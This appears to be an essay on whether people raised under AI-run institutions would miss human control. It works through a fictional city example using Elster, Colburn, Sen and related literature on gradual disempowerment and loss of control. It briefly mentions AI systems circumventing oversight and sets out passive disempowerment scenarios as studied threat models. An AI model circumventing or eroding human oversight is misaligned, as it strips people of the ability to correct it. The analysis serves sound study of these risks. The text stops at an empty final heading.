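# Adaptive preferences and shifting baselines among people born into AI-run institutions

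## The question, the terms and a running example

Adaptive preferences and shifting baselines can both lead people to accept conditions that others with different experience would reject. An adaptive preference is one that adjusts to what is, or seems, available to the person who has it. A shifting baseline is a standard of what is normal that moves as people judge change against the conditions they have known. Philosophers developed the first idea and ecologists the second, neither with AI in mind, but both are relevant to what might happen if one generation let AI systems run its institutions. People who grew up afterwards might not miss the control that human beings once had. Their contentment might be evidence that the decision was right, or it might make it harder to see what had been lost.

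An AI-run institution is a public or private body in which AI systems make the consequential decisions, regardless of how much formal authority people keep. Human control means people's effective ability to set, contest and reverse what an institution does. A council that has the legal right to change a rule but no practical way to do so has lost control of that rule. The founding generation is the people who decide on the handover. The successor generation is the people who grow up after it and have not known the earlier arrangement. No successor generation exists yet, so any claim about one rests on inference from other cases.

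### A city hands over three services

In this report's running example, a city council puts an AI system in charge of school places, social housing and welfare benefits. Residents approve the plan in a referendum, and the services get better. Families hear about school places within days, the housing list moves, and benefits arrive on time with fewer mistakes. The law still lets the council change any rule or switch the system off. But over the next ten years, the officers who understood the old allocation rules retire and the council does not replace them. The criteria become so interdependent that a change in housing priority upsets school catchments and benefit entitlements. Councillors who propose an amendment receive a forecast of the damage, written by the same system, which nobody at the council can check. By year ten the council can no longer set or reverse the rules in practice,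 although no one voted to give up that power.

Ruth was forty when she voted for the handover. Callum was five, and remembers at most a long wait with his mother in a housing office. Nadia was born thirty years after the vote. The system picked her family's flat and will pick her school. Ruth belongs to the founding generation and Nadia to the successor generation. Callum falls between them, because he lived under the old arrangement but was too young to recognize it as an arrangement.

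The example deliberately presents the system favorably. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case that went much worse, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Between 2013 and 2019, AI systems that flagged "high-risk" applicants discriminated against certain groups, and thousands of families faced false accusations of fraud. Those families had every reason to know that something was wrong, while Nadia has none.

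### Missing it, doing well without it, and having had the right

Whether Nadia would miss human control is a psychological question. Researchers could in principle answer it by observing whether she complains, backs candidates who promise to bring the housing officers back, or would give anything up for a say in the rules. She may do none of this and still have lost something. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pooled the judgements of 272 experts. Its entry for loss of human agency covers delegation that may leave people feeling disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life, or cognitively enfeebled. Nadia does not feel disempowered, and that is the only one of these effects that would be sure to come up if someone asked her how she was.

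Whether Nadia's contentment shows that the city is doing well depends on how she would feel if it were doing badly. Let C be her contentment and W the city's doing well by some standard other than her contentment. C supports W only to the extent that P(C | W) exceeds P(C | not W). Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten people would be content under good rules and eight in ten under bad ones. An observer who thought it 50% likely that the city was doing well should raise that only to about 53% on learning that Nadia is content. If people raised under the system would be equally likely to be content either way, the observer's estimate should not change. Her contentment would still matter, since being content is part of living well, but nobody could use it to judge anything else.

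Nadia's feelings do not settle the ethical question of whether the handover was rightful. She could badly miss human control even if the handover was rightful, for example because the old housing office was corrupt and no other remedy existed. She could also be happy, with good reason, even if Ruth's generation gave away something that was not theirs alone to give.

Arguments of this kind tend to confuse contentment with endorsement. Nadia is content if she is satisfied with life under the system and wants no change to it, even if she has never thought about an alternative. She endorses the system if she has compared it with other arrangements, including human-run ones, and judges it acceptable or better. Her endorsement is stronger evidence in the system's favour than her contentment, though she makes the comparison with values she picked up while living under the system. Chin and colleagues,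 writing about recommender systems and AI companions, observe that people whose goals drift under such influence experience the drift as a change in their authentic preferences.

Consent is an act, given at a particular time and for particular things. Ruth consented when she voted, but Callum was too young to vote and Nadia had not been born. Ruth agreed only to let an AI system run three services under the council's authority, and never to a council that could not take them back. Legitimacy is the rightful standing of an institution or decision, as distinct from people's belief that it has such standing, and the two can diverge. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses the term "legitimacy laundering" for one way this might happen, in which an institution opens formal channels for objections, wins trust by seeming to take them seriously,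 and uses that trust to delegate still more. In the city, this could be an appeals register that residents write to every week but that has never changed any of the criteria. Legitimacy laundering is a proposed concept, and the effect has not yet been observed.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

The city lost control although nobody set out to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how the same could happen to whole societies. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any AI seizing power. The paper claims that economies, cultures and states now give people a fair amount of what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep institutions responsive explicitly when they vote, choose what to buy, strike and boycott. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that an implicit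 influence matters more, which is that institutions cannot function without human labour and thought. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has reason to educate them and concede them some rights. Its officials can also use their discretion or refuse an order. Before the handover, the city's housing officers could bend a rule for a family with a sick child, or tell a newspaper about a bad rule.

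When AI systems take over the work, the implicit mechanism disappears. Competition is enough to remove it, without anyone voting to do so. Firms and states that insist on human involvement lose ground to those that do not. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop investing in the human skills for it, which makes the replacement easier.

The explicit mechanism then weakens too, because much of its force came from the implicit one. A strike cannot stop an office that has no workers. Households can steer an economy through their purchases only while they have money to spend, and most get it from wages. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US GDP has been around 60% for over a century. Voters can still replace politicians, but the politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is.

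Attempts to fix the problem can move it elsewhere. Suppose the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People are then provided for, but they depend on the state's payments while the state no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which draw on oil or similar revenue and can be less accountable to their citizens. At the end of the process people are disempowered, meaning that they cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, even though each AI system may have done exactly what its operators asked.

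This is a chain of incentives illustrated with historical examples, and nobody has measured it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes what looks like its weakest assumption, that people will let it happen. The scenario includes plenty of feedback that speeds the slide but none that restrains it. Yet disruptive technologies have repeatedly met organised resistance, from the Luddites of 1811–1812 and the Swing Riots of the 1830s to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. Jedlička also expects countries with different institutions to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways, which makes a uniform worldwide slide unlikely.

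The point about resistance counts against the argument for Ruth's generation, but it is less clear that it does for Nadia's. The textile workers who broke power looms were defending a way of working they knew, and Nadia has nothing similar to defend. The point about different speeds may matter more in her case, because if a neighbouring city still runs its own housing list, she can go and see how it works.

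### Prosperity without influence

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, distinguishes absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they keep considerable wealth but their share of influence shrinks. In a state with relative disempowerment, crime falls, petty corruption declines, public services run more efficiently and elections continue. But citizens, and even politicians, no longer steer high-level decisions, and anyone who wants to review an AI system's decision may need another AI system to do it. For culture, the paper draws a parallel with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and inter-tribal ties are in some ways livelier than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. For the economy, it considers people losing control of its direction an enormous loss of human potential,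 even if the quality of life never drops.

The imagined city is a case of relative disempowerment, the kind in which people are most likely to be content. Hungry people can object to their situation without knowing any history, but Nadia could find out what she lacks only by comparison.

That makes it hard to say by what measure her situation is worse. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and they explicitly do not claim that an aligned system is just. They also concede in a footnote that culture shapes what people want, and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom as a central source of flourishing would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many cultures through most of history. Their answer is that one can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That may be right, but it replaces the satisfaction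 of wants with welfare as the standard, and somebody then has to say what welfare includes. Under their definition, taken literally, the city's alignment could rise between year ten and year sixty with no change in the system, just because residents who wanted a say have died and been replaced by residents who do not want one.

The problem also affects measurement. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that we lack external reference points for measuring alignment in many of these systems. They propose proxies, including the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in legal processes and policy, and how far democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. An auditor could do something similar in the city by counting the rule changes each year that began with a councillor and took effect. The count would be zero regardless of how Nadia felt about it. The auditor could therefore observe the loss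 of influence even among people who do not notice it, but the count would not measure how much that influence was worth.

### Delegation that people can take back

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss, in which people delegate out of trust or competitive pressure until the decisions are too complex or opaque for them to intervene. The city is a passive case. Its loss may or may not be permanent, and definitions differ on whether "loss of control" implies permanence. Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserve the term for situations with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss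 of Control Playbook*, found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply permanence. Their scale runs from minor deviations to human extinction. It uses economic impact as a proxy for severity and persistence and excludes human disempowerment as too uncertain, so a city whose services had improved would barely register on it.

A test that fits the city better comes from Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. For them, permanent disempowerment requires that people have lost meaningful influence and also that no realistic means of restoring it remains. Dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. They keep the two conditions apart with two quantities:

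- H(t), between 0 and 1, is the effective agency that people have at time t. It is conceptual shorthand, and the interval is not a calibrated scale.
- Q = P(people keep or regain meaningful agency | F) is a probability, where F is the process that threatens their agency.

Sienicki and Sienicki draw the distinction for humanity as a whole, but it also works for a city. At year ten, H is low for the three services. Q may still be fairly high, because retired housing officers live nearby and Ruth remembers what it was like to hold a councillor to account. By the time Nadia can vote, nearly fifty years after the handover, most of that experience and memory is gone. Even then, a low Q would be a forecast, and a claim of permanence would need separate evidence that restoration will stay out of reach.

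One reason Q might fall is that human expertise could become too expensive to rebuild. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a "reversibility threshold", past which rebuilding this expertise would take such large and sustained investment, in competition with AI systems that already perform well, that no institution could rationally choose it. Where the threshold lies is an open question.

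Chin and colleagues recommend staying on the near side by giving AI systems responsibility in small, reversible steps. They cite Klarna, a payments company that said its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. Service quality then fell, especially in unusual cases, and the company committed to hiring people again. Klarna reversed course because its managers noticed the decline. In the city, the service got better, so no failure prompts anyone to review the arrangement.

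A second reason has to do with what people want. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they hold that one must always specify who has it and at what level. Nadia, with a secure flat and benefits that arrive on time, may have more control over her own life than Ruth had, even though the residents acting together through their council have none. Chin and colleagues warn that, in the extreme, an irreversible loss of control erodes people's capacity to set goals as well as to achieve them. Somebody would have to set the goal of taking back the housing list. If nobody in Nadia's generation does, the council could stay powerless even where rebuilding would be quite manageable, and contentment would then help make the loss permanent.

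### Where evidence can come from

No real city has gone through these decades, so the evidence that bears on Nadia's case has to come from other settings. Philosophers have analysed how desires adjust to what people can get, and how much weight contentment deserves when people are deprived. Ecologists have compared what people of different ages consider normal for the same surroundings. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on how people respond to restrictions and what they will give up to keep making a decision themselves. Social scientists have studied populations that grew up under institutions they did not choose. Researchers can also observe how people use AI now and survey the young about it, though even the youngest people today have grown up with institutions that people still largely run.

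## Elster's account of sour grapes

Utilitarians judge institutions by how well they satisfy people's wants. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster challenged this standard in a chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) and then in his own book, *Sour Grapes* (1983). People tend to adjust their aspirations to their possibilities. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of justice if the options open to them have already shaped those wants.

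Elster's example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. The fox thinks so only because he is convinced that he cannot have them, so his lack of interest cannot justify keeping them from him. A utilitarian who took the fox's preferences as given would miss this and see no loss in withholding the grapes. Similarly, suppose that fifteen years after the city's vote, Ruth tells a survey that she does not mind who sets the housing rules. If she stopped minding because she saw that the council could no longer change them, her answer is a poor reason for leaving the council powerless.

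### The fox's belief and the fox's desire

The fox at first wants the grapes but finds that he cannot reach them, which frustrates him. A process that he neither chooses nor notices then eases the frustration. Elster likens it to what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance, in which people relieve the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash.

The process can change the fox's belief or his desire. If his belief changes, he wants sweet grapes as much as ever but has persuaded himself that this bunch is not sweet, which Elster classes as wishful thinking. If his desire changes, he no longer wants the grapes, though he may know they are sweet. Elster calls only this second case an adaptive preference. By that standard, the French version of the fable is about wishful thinking, because its fox believes the grapes are too green. Elster's human example is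 someone who misses a promotion. He may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a convenient belief about the situation, or that the top job is not worth having, which is a new evaluation of the job.

Evidence can correct a belief more easily than a desire. A fox who thinks the grapes are sour would learn otherwise by eating one, but a fox who has stopped wanting grapes could eat one, agree that it was sweet and walk away. Ruth may have come to believe that the council always ran housing badly, and she could learn from the old records that she is wrong. But if she no longer wants a say, reading the records may not make her want one again.

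The difference also matters to utilitarians. They can reasonably ignore frustration from irrational beliefs, but to ignore frustration from ambitious wants they would need a way to judge wants themselves, which the standard theory lacks. Yet it can be hard to tell which kind of frustration people have. *The American Soldier*, a study of US servicemen cited by Elster, found more frustration with the promotion system where the chances of promotion were better. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to inflated expectations. Elster suggests that frequent promotion may instead have released soldiers from adaptive preferences, so that they began to want what they had previously given up on. If he is right, a population's lack of complaint could reflect how little people think they can get.

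### Learning, precommitment, manipulation and character planning

Several other processes bring wants into line with possibilities, and Elster does not object to all of them. A farm labourer who dreads moving to the city may come to prefer city life once he has moved. His new preference deserves more weight than his old one if he has learned what city life is like, because he now knows both sides, but not if he has merely got used to it. Elster distinguishes the two by whether the preference would reverse if the labourer returned to the countryside. One that came from habituation should reverse, while one that came from learning should last. He adds that this test is imperfect, since addiction can also produce preferences that do not reverse. In Ruth's case, restoring the council's power would be the equivalent of sending the labourer home. If she then wanted a say again, her earlier indifference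 had probably been resignation.

Precommitment means deliberately restricting one's own options, as when people marry partly to stop themselves from leaving on a whim. The preference causes the restriction, which is the reverse of sour grapes. Ruth's vote was a mild precommitment, because she wanted faster services and accepted an AI system to get them. But Elster warns that a restriction can later sustain the preference that led someone to choose it.

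People can also want little because others have deliberately manipulated them. Elster considers this plainly wrong, but he doubts that it explains much of the contentment of subject populations. Drawing on the historian Paul Veyne's work on authority in the ancient world, he argues that resignation benefits rulers but arises because their subjects find frustration intolerable. Subjects may invent an ideology that justifies their oppression, but that does not make them responsible for the oppression itself. If Elster is right, the residents could come to accept the system without any persuasion from it or its operators.

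Character planning, which Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommended, means deliberately changing one's own desires. The planner recognises that he is frustrated, understands why and sets out to want something else. In sour grapes, a drive changes the desires without the person's awareness, or "behind my back", as Elster puts it. He thinks planners usually learn to value what they can have, while people with sour grapes tend to belittle what they cannot have. Sour grapes also tends to leave people wanting less than they could get. He suggests that when real chances of advancement fall below some threshold, people expect none at all. The residents might likewise give up on controlling the housing rules even though the council could still recover that control with effort.

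Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, distinguishes sour grapes from character planning by whether the person's resulting preferences are coherent, as they are after character planning but not after sour grapes. Ben Colburn, in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), reports that Bovens relies on a contrast between particular things and kinds of thing. Someone with sour grapes ranks one particular thing lower without reconsidering what makes things of that kind desirable, while a planner can revise the reasons behind the ranking.

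Suppose Ruth still believes that people should be able to remove whoever makes the rules they live under, and applies this to the police and the tax office, but no longer wants it for housing. Unless she can say what is special about housing, her preference does not fit her reasons. If she had thought it through and concluded that fair results matter more to her than having a say, her preferences would fit together again. Colburn does not adopt this proposal. He sides with David Zimmerman, who objects that Bovens is wrong to look at the content of preferences and misses important variants of sour grapes as a result.

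### When a want is autonomous

Elster objects to adaptive preferences because they are not autonomous, meaning roughly that they are not the person's own. He develops the idea of autonomy through a discussion of freedom. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if being free meant being able to do whatever one wants, a ruler could free people by conditioning them to lose their unsatisfied desires. Elster instead defines a free person as one who can do all the things that he autonomously wants to do. He admits that he cannot define an autonomous want. He can list processes that make a want non-autonomous, but he cannot be confident that every want formed without them is autonomous.

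What he does have is a way of ruling out adaptive preferences. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, is also free not to do it, and knows all this, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. Elster therefore makes a person's freedom depend on the number and importance of the things that he:

- wants to do,
- is free to do, and
- is free not to do.

A want can still count as autonomous when the person is not free to do otherwise, though the evidence for this is weaker. If he wants many other things he cannot have, he evidently does not adjust his wants in general to what is possible. If a resident constantly demands a bigger flat and a better school but accepts the system's authority, his acceptance is therefore stronger evidence in the system's favour than that of a resident who is satisfied with everything.

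Elster tentatively adds a condition for when a person's options change. Let P₁ be the person's strict preferences when the available options are S₁, and P₂ their strict preferences when the options are S₂. There should be no x and y such that x P₁ y and y P₂ x. Preference may weaken into indifference, and indifference may become preference, but no strict preference should reverse. A fox who turns away from grapes has no reason to reverse his ranking of raspberries and strawberries. Elster's example of a reversal is a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who, once inside, comes to rank being a guard above even being a free civilian.

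Suppose Ruth preferred housing officers with discretion to a rigid points queue before the handover, and now prefers the queue, although the city offers neither. Her reversal would break the condition. That would be suspicious but not conclusive, because she might have learned since then that the officers used their discretion to favour their friends.

### Did the Industrial Revolution make people better off?

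Elster tests utilitarianism on Britain between 1750 and 1850. Historians who disputed whether welfare rose or fell in that period looked at wages, mortality, illness and employment. Elster also asks whether people were worse off if industry raised their aspirations faster than their ability to satisfy them.

Elster considers three states of society. x is a society without industry, y is the industrial society that emerged, and z is a possible industrial society whose benefits are larger or more widely shared. He supposes that people in x think x is the best of the three, while people in y rank z first, y second and x third. He also supposes that total satisfaction, given the wants people have in each state, is higher in x than in y. He gives no figures, so the numbers in this table are invented to fit his assumptions.

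| State | Total satisfaction judged by pre-industrial wants | Total satisfaction judged by industrial wants |
|---|---|---|
| x: before industry | 10 | 4 |
| y: industry as it emerged | 8 | 7 |
| z: industry with greater benefits | 7 | 9 |

People got 10 units of satisfaction from x under their old wants, and they get 7 from y under their new ones. Yet they would refuse to go back, because x would now give them only 4. An ordinal utilitarian, who uses only rankings, cannot recommend either one, since the old and new wants rank them differently. A cardinal utilitarian, who adds up amounts of satisfaction, must say that x was better.

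Elster rejects the cardinal answer. He argues that some of the new frustration arose because people were released from adaptive preferences, and that the smallest loss of welfare cannot always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. He compares always putting welfare first to solving social problems with "vast doses of tranquillisers". But he concedes that his argument has a gap, because some of the frustration may have come from irrational hopes, and he sees no simple way to separate these from new aspirations. In *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, Sandven (1999) rejects a premise the argument depends on, that being autonomous fundamentally conflicts with adjusting one's desires to what is possible.

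Satisfaction in the city could instead rise as residents stop wanting a say. If Elster is right about Britain, that rise would not by itself show that the handover was an improvement. But he says only that autonomy sometimes outweighs welfare and gives no way to compare the two, so it remains open whether autonomy matters more than getting a stalled housing list moving.

### Losing a desire and never forming one

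Elster's fox wanted the grapes before he decided they were sour. Ruth's case is similar if she once cared who set the housing rules and then stopped. Nadia may never have wanted a say, in which case she had no frustration to relieve.

Most of Elster's tests require a change in a person's options, and Nadia has known only one set. His condition against reversed preferences compares what a person prefers under two sets of options, and the reversibility test would require returning her to an earlier situation that she never lived in. The test of freedom to do otherwise does apply to her, but it cannot clear her preference of suspicion because she has no practical way to live outside the system. Elster also holds that having few options makes adaptive preferences more likely, and that one may suspect them whenever the best thing available is also the best thing a person can imagine. Both points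 fit Nadia and are grounds for suspicion, but they do not identify a process by which her preference went wrong.

Ruth's contemporaries might stop wanting a say because they cannot have one, then teach their children that housing rules are no business for ordinary people. Elster's mechanism would have operated in the parents, and Nadia would have inherited the result without having been frustrated herself. Alternatively, Nadia might go through the process herself on a smaller scale. At fifteen, she might object to her school place, write to the appeals register, hear nothing and decide that appeals are for cranks. If such episodes are common, Elster's account covers more of the successor generation than it first appears to. Researchers could look for them by following young people over time.

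Elster also suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on people having had an earlier desire. A society could systematically let people try alternatives without committing themselves, and then base its choices on their informed preferences. Nadia might spend two years in a town where people still allocate the housing. Elster sees a drawback here too, because people who moved to the countryside every second year of childhood would choose better between town and country but would have "less substance as persons".

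### Influence that works only while hidden

Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy, but thinks that Elster never explains why. In his book Elster treats autonomy as "a mere residual", what remains after he has removed the desires that bad processes produced. But then nobody can say what makes those processes bad without going round in a circle. Colburn also rejects three ways of separating sour grapes from character planning that he finds in Elster:

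- *Sour grapes is causal.* Character planning has causes too, unless planners somehow escape physical determinism.
- *Sour grapes is unconscious.* So are hunger and sleepiness, and nobody thinks that they threaten autonomy.
- *In character planning, higher-order desires shape lower ones.* A higher-order desire can itself be suspect. Colburn takes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman the case of a wife, brought up to be obedient, who wants to have only obedient desires and so unconsciously suppresses her dislike of washing the dishes.

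In Colburn's own account, people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. They need not have consciously reflected on their values, as long as they would endorse them if they did. Their reflection must also be independent, and covert influence destroys independence. An influence is covert if it explains a preference only while the person is unaware of it. Colburn illustrates this with a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and think they want it for its taste. Once they learn about the advertisements, they either find their own reasons for wanting it or disown the craving, so the advertisements no longer explain what they want.

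The fox fits this account because he could not go on thinking the grapes sour if he knew that his only reason for thinking so was that he could not reach them. Character planners knowingly change what they want, so they can understand why they have their new wants. The definition does not require an earlier, frustrated desire, so it can be applied to Nadia.

In his later *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), Colburn proposes that satisfying a preference makes a person's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. If that is right, and Nadia's preference for the system has a covert explanation, then satisfying it does not itself make her life go better, though her feeling of contentment could still have value.

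### The person's own appraisal

Donald Bruckner is more sympathetic to adaptive preferences. He includes preferences formed under constraint from the start as well as those that change, and he thinks many that other philosophers call irrational are rational and worth pursuing. He uses the person's own appraisal to separate the good ones from the bad. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) denies that Colburn has shown anything wrong with a preference merely because it arose covertly. He suspects that Colburn conflates the reasons that cause a preference with the reasons that justify it, and he distinguishes what first produced a preference from what sustains it. He also says that the person should reflect on both the content of the preference and the process that formed it.

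This second requirement matters a great deal for Nadia. She could easily approve of fast decisions and a secure flat. But to judge how she came to prefer the system, she would have to learn how the council lost control of the rules, and that she grew up among people who had stopped expecting to get it back. It is hard to say how much she must know, because approval without any knowledge of alternatives would prove little, but nobody knows every alternative fully.

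### Verdicts on Ruth, Callum and Nadia

If all three are now content to have no say in the housing rules, and Ruth's wish for one faded after she saw that the council was powerless, the four accounts lead to different verdicts.

| | Elster | Bovens | Colburn | Bruckner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Adaptive, if the change happened unnoticed | Incoherent, if she still wants a say over comparable institutions | Not autonomous while the explanation has to stay hidden | Acceptable, if she approves of the preference and of how it arose |
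| Callum | Doubtful: he had little or no wish to lose | Probably coherent | Depends on whether he could know the explanation and keep the preference | Acceptable on the same terms as Ruth's |
| Nadia | Suspect, but the mechanism is missing | Coherent | Depends, as for Callum | Adaptive from the start, and acceptable on the same terms as Ruth's |

Ruth is the easiest case to fault, but she is also the best placed to defend herself, because she can remember wanting a say and, if someone points out when she stopped, can ask herself why. She might conclude that she gave up because nothing could be done, and that she is glad she did. Bruckner could accept this. Colburn could too from then on, provided her reasons for being glad now explain the preference.

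Callum's only memory of the human-run system is a wait in the housing office, from which he learned something about the service but nothing about being able to change the rules. He is therefore less informed than he could easily seem, even though he has lived under both arrangements and Elster gives more weight to people who know both sides. If he says that he has seen the human-run system and would not want it back, he is judging it only by the wait.

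Nadia does well on Bovens's test because she has never held a general principle that her acceptance of the system could contradict. People who grow up without an idea will show no conflict with it, so coherence is least informative for the generation born into AI-run institutions.

On Colburn's account, the verdict on Nadia depends on what she thinks her reasons are. Suppose she says, "I'm used to it, it works, and I'd rather spend my evenings on something else." That may be the true explanation, and she can state it openly, so the influence on her is not covert. Suppose instead she says that human officials are always slow and corrupt, but she believes this only because she has never had an alternative to the system, and would stop believing it if she realised that. Then she is in the same position as the fox, even though she never wanted the thing she now criticises. A survey of satisfaction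 alone would record the same answer in both cases.

Colburn and Bruckner disagree most clearly about a Nadia of the second kind who is never prompted to think about her preference. Colburn can already say that she has not decided for herself. Bruckner would judge the preference by how she would appraise it, not by its hidden origin alone. To find out, someone would have to tell her how the preference arose, and by then the people who remember may be dead and the system she is judging may hold the records.

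## Sen and Nussbaum on contentment under deprivation

Elster had trouble saying what was wrong with Nadia's preference because she had no earlier desire to lose. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum avoid this problem by looking at what a person lacks. If she lacks something important, they distrust her contentment, whether she gave up wanting it or never thought of it. Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that Elster's concept refers only to a process and assumes nothing about what is objectively good for people, while capability theorists worry about deprived people who report more well-being than their circumstances warrant.

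The drawback of this approach is that someone has to specify what Nadia needs and show that she lacks it, which is easy enough with food but much harder with a say over housing rules.

### Desires that fit what seems feasible

Sen's *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) is mainly about women in poor households. He observes that deprived groups may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, resigned to their fate, or willing to accept the established order as legitimate. People in that position have reason to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems feasible, because this spares them constant disappointment. But it also hides their deprivation from anyone who measures well-being by happiness or satisfied desires. On such a measure, an underfed woman who has learned to expect little may seem as well off as a well-fed woman who expects a lot.

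Sen proposes looking at functionings and capabilities instead. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, reading, or taking part in community life. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses it. Sen counts the ability to be happy as one capability among others, but he rejects happiness as the measure of the rest.

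Sen rejects the argument, made by some scholars, that the idea of personal welfare does not apply to a typical rural Indian woman because she would find a question about it unintelligible or answer it by describing how her family was doing. He replies that such perceptions can change when women enter politics or take paid work, and that undernourishment harms a woman whether or not she thinks of herself as having interests of her own. He also points to population figures, which show a shortfall that nobody could have discovered by asking the survivors how satisfied they were. With the same number of men and the average African ratio of women to men, India would have had about 30 million more women.

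Sen adds that acute inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived". To explain how, he starts from the mathematician John Nash's model of bargaining, in which two people gain from cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gains. Let u₁ and u₂ be what they get under an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ what they would get if cooperation broke down. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). If they are dividing 10 units and would each get nothing without a deal, they get 5 each. If the first person could get 4 units without a deal and the second would still get nothing, the first gets 7 and the second gets 3.

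Sen thinks this model leaves out how people see themselves and each other. Other things being equal, he expects a person to get a worse deal if:

- she would be worse off should cooperation break down,
- she attaches less value to her own well-being, or
- she seems to contribute less to the household.

A woman who gets a poor deal also tends to get less education and fewer skills, which weakens her position the next time she bargains. This pattern, which Sen calls "feedback transmission", can pass from one generation to the next.

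Sen was writing about families, and an AI system that allocates flats need not have interests of its own. But someone whose interests conflict with the residents' may later control the system. The residents would then have little to bargain with, for the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give, and would be used to asking for nothing. Their contentment would contribute to their bad treatment and also keep others from noticing it.

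### What the health surveys found

Sen's best-known evidence comes from people's reports of their own health. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, near Calcutta. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, takes the results from Sen, and class notes from Pomona College quote her figures. Among widowers, 45.6% rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". Yet widows tended to be especially deprived in basic health and nutrition, so one would expect them to report worse health.

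The evidence that the widows were in poor health is a generalisation about widows as a group and does not come from examining these women. The figures are simple percentages, so a difference in age between widows and widowers could account for part of the gap. A student in the Pomona class warned against taking such examples at face value, since the women may have had other priorities. None of the widows answered "indifferent", which may mean that they understood the question differently from the men.

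Sen (2002), in *Health*, contrasts "internal" views of health, based on the patient's perceptions, with "external" views, based on observation by doctors or other trained people. He compares the Indian states of Kerala and Bihar with the United States. Kerala had nearly universal literacy among the young, a life expectancy of about 74 years, and the most reported illness of any Indian state. Bihar had low life expectancy and the least reported illness. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans. Anyone who relied on self-reports would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three and the United States the least healthy.

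The Indian figures for reported illness date from the mid-1970s and the American ones from the mid-1980s, so differences between the surveys may have exaggerated the gap. But the same pattern appears within India. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although life expectancy and mortality figures indicate that the poor are in worse health.

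Later studies have compared self-reports with other information about the same people, which is a stronger test than comparing groups. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with their diagnostic test results and found that the reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, used a 1995–96 survey that recorded both older people's ratings of their own health and objective indicators of disability and illness. They found that a woman's region generally had a significant effect on how she perceived her health.

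A low rate of reported illness could therefore arise in several ways:

- People may be ill but expect no better, which is the case Sen has in mind.
- They may have an illness that nobody has diagnosed. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so a person can fail to report it without having lowered her expectations at all.
- They may know that they are ill but prefer not to complain, or care more about something else.
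- They may be healthy.

Self-reports are still useful. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review by Idler and Benyamini, which found that self-ratings improved the prediction of mortality in the great majority of studies. In some Indian data, people with no education also report more sickness than the most educated, as one would expect if the reports followed real illness. The surveys show only that it is risky to compare the answers of groups with different knowledge and expectations, and Ruth's and Nadia's generations would be two such groups.

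The surveys also measure beliefs about health, while Sen's argument is about desires. There is less evidence about desires. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of British people born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education chose to stay. But Robeyns also cites David Clark, who reviewed the argument for development studies and found only "limited support" for it in the available evidence.

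The researchers in India could check self-reports against blood pressure or death rates, and few people dispute that an early death is bad for the person who dies. But Nadia could accept an auditor's finding that councillors no longer change any rules and still ask why that should matter to her.

### Nussbaum's list

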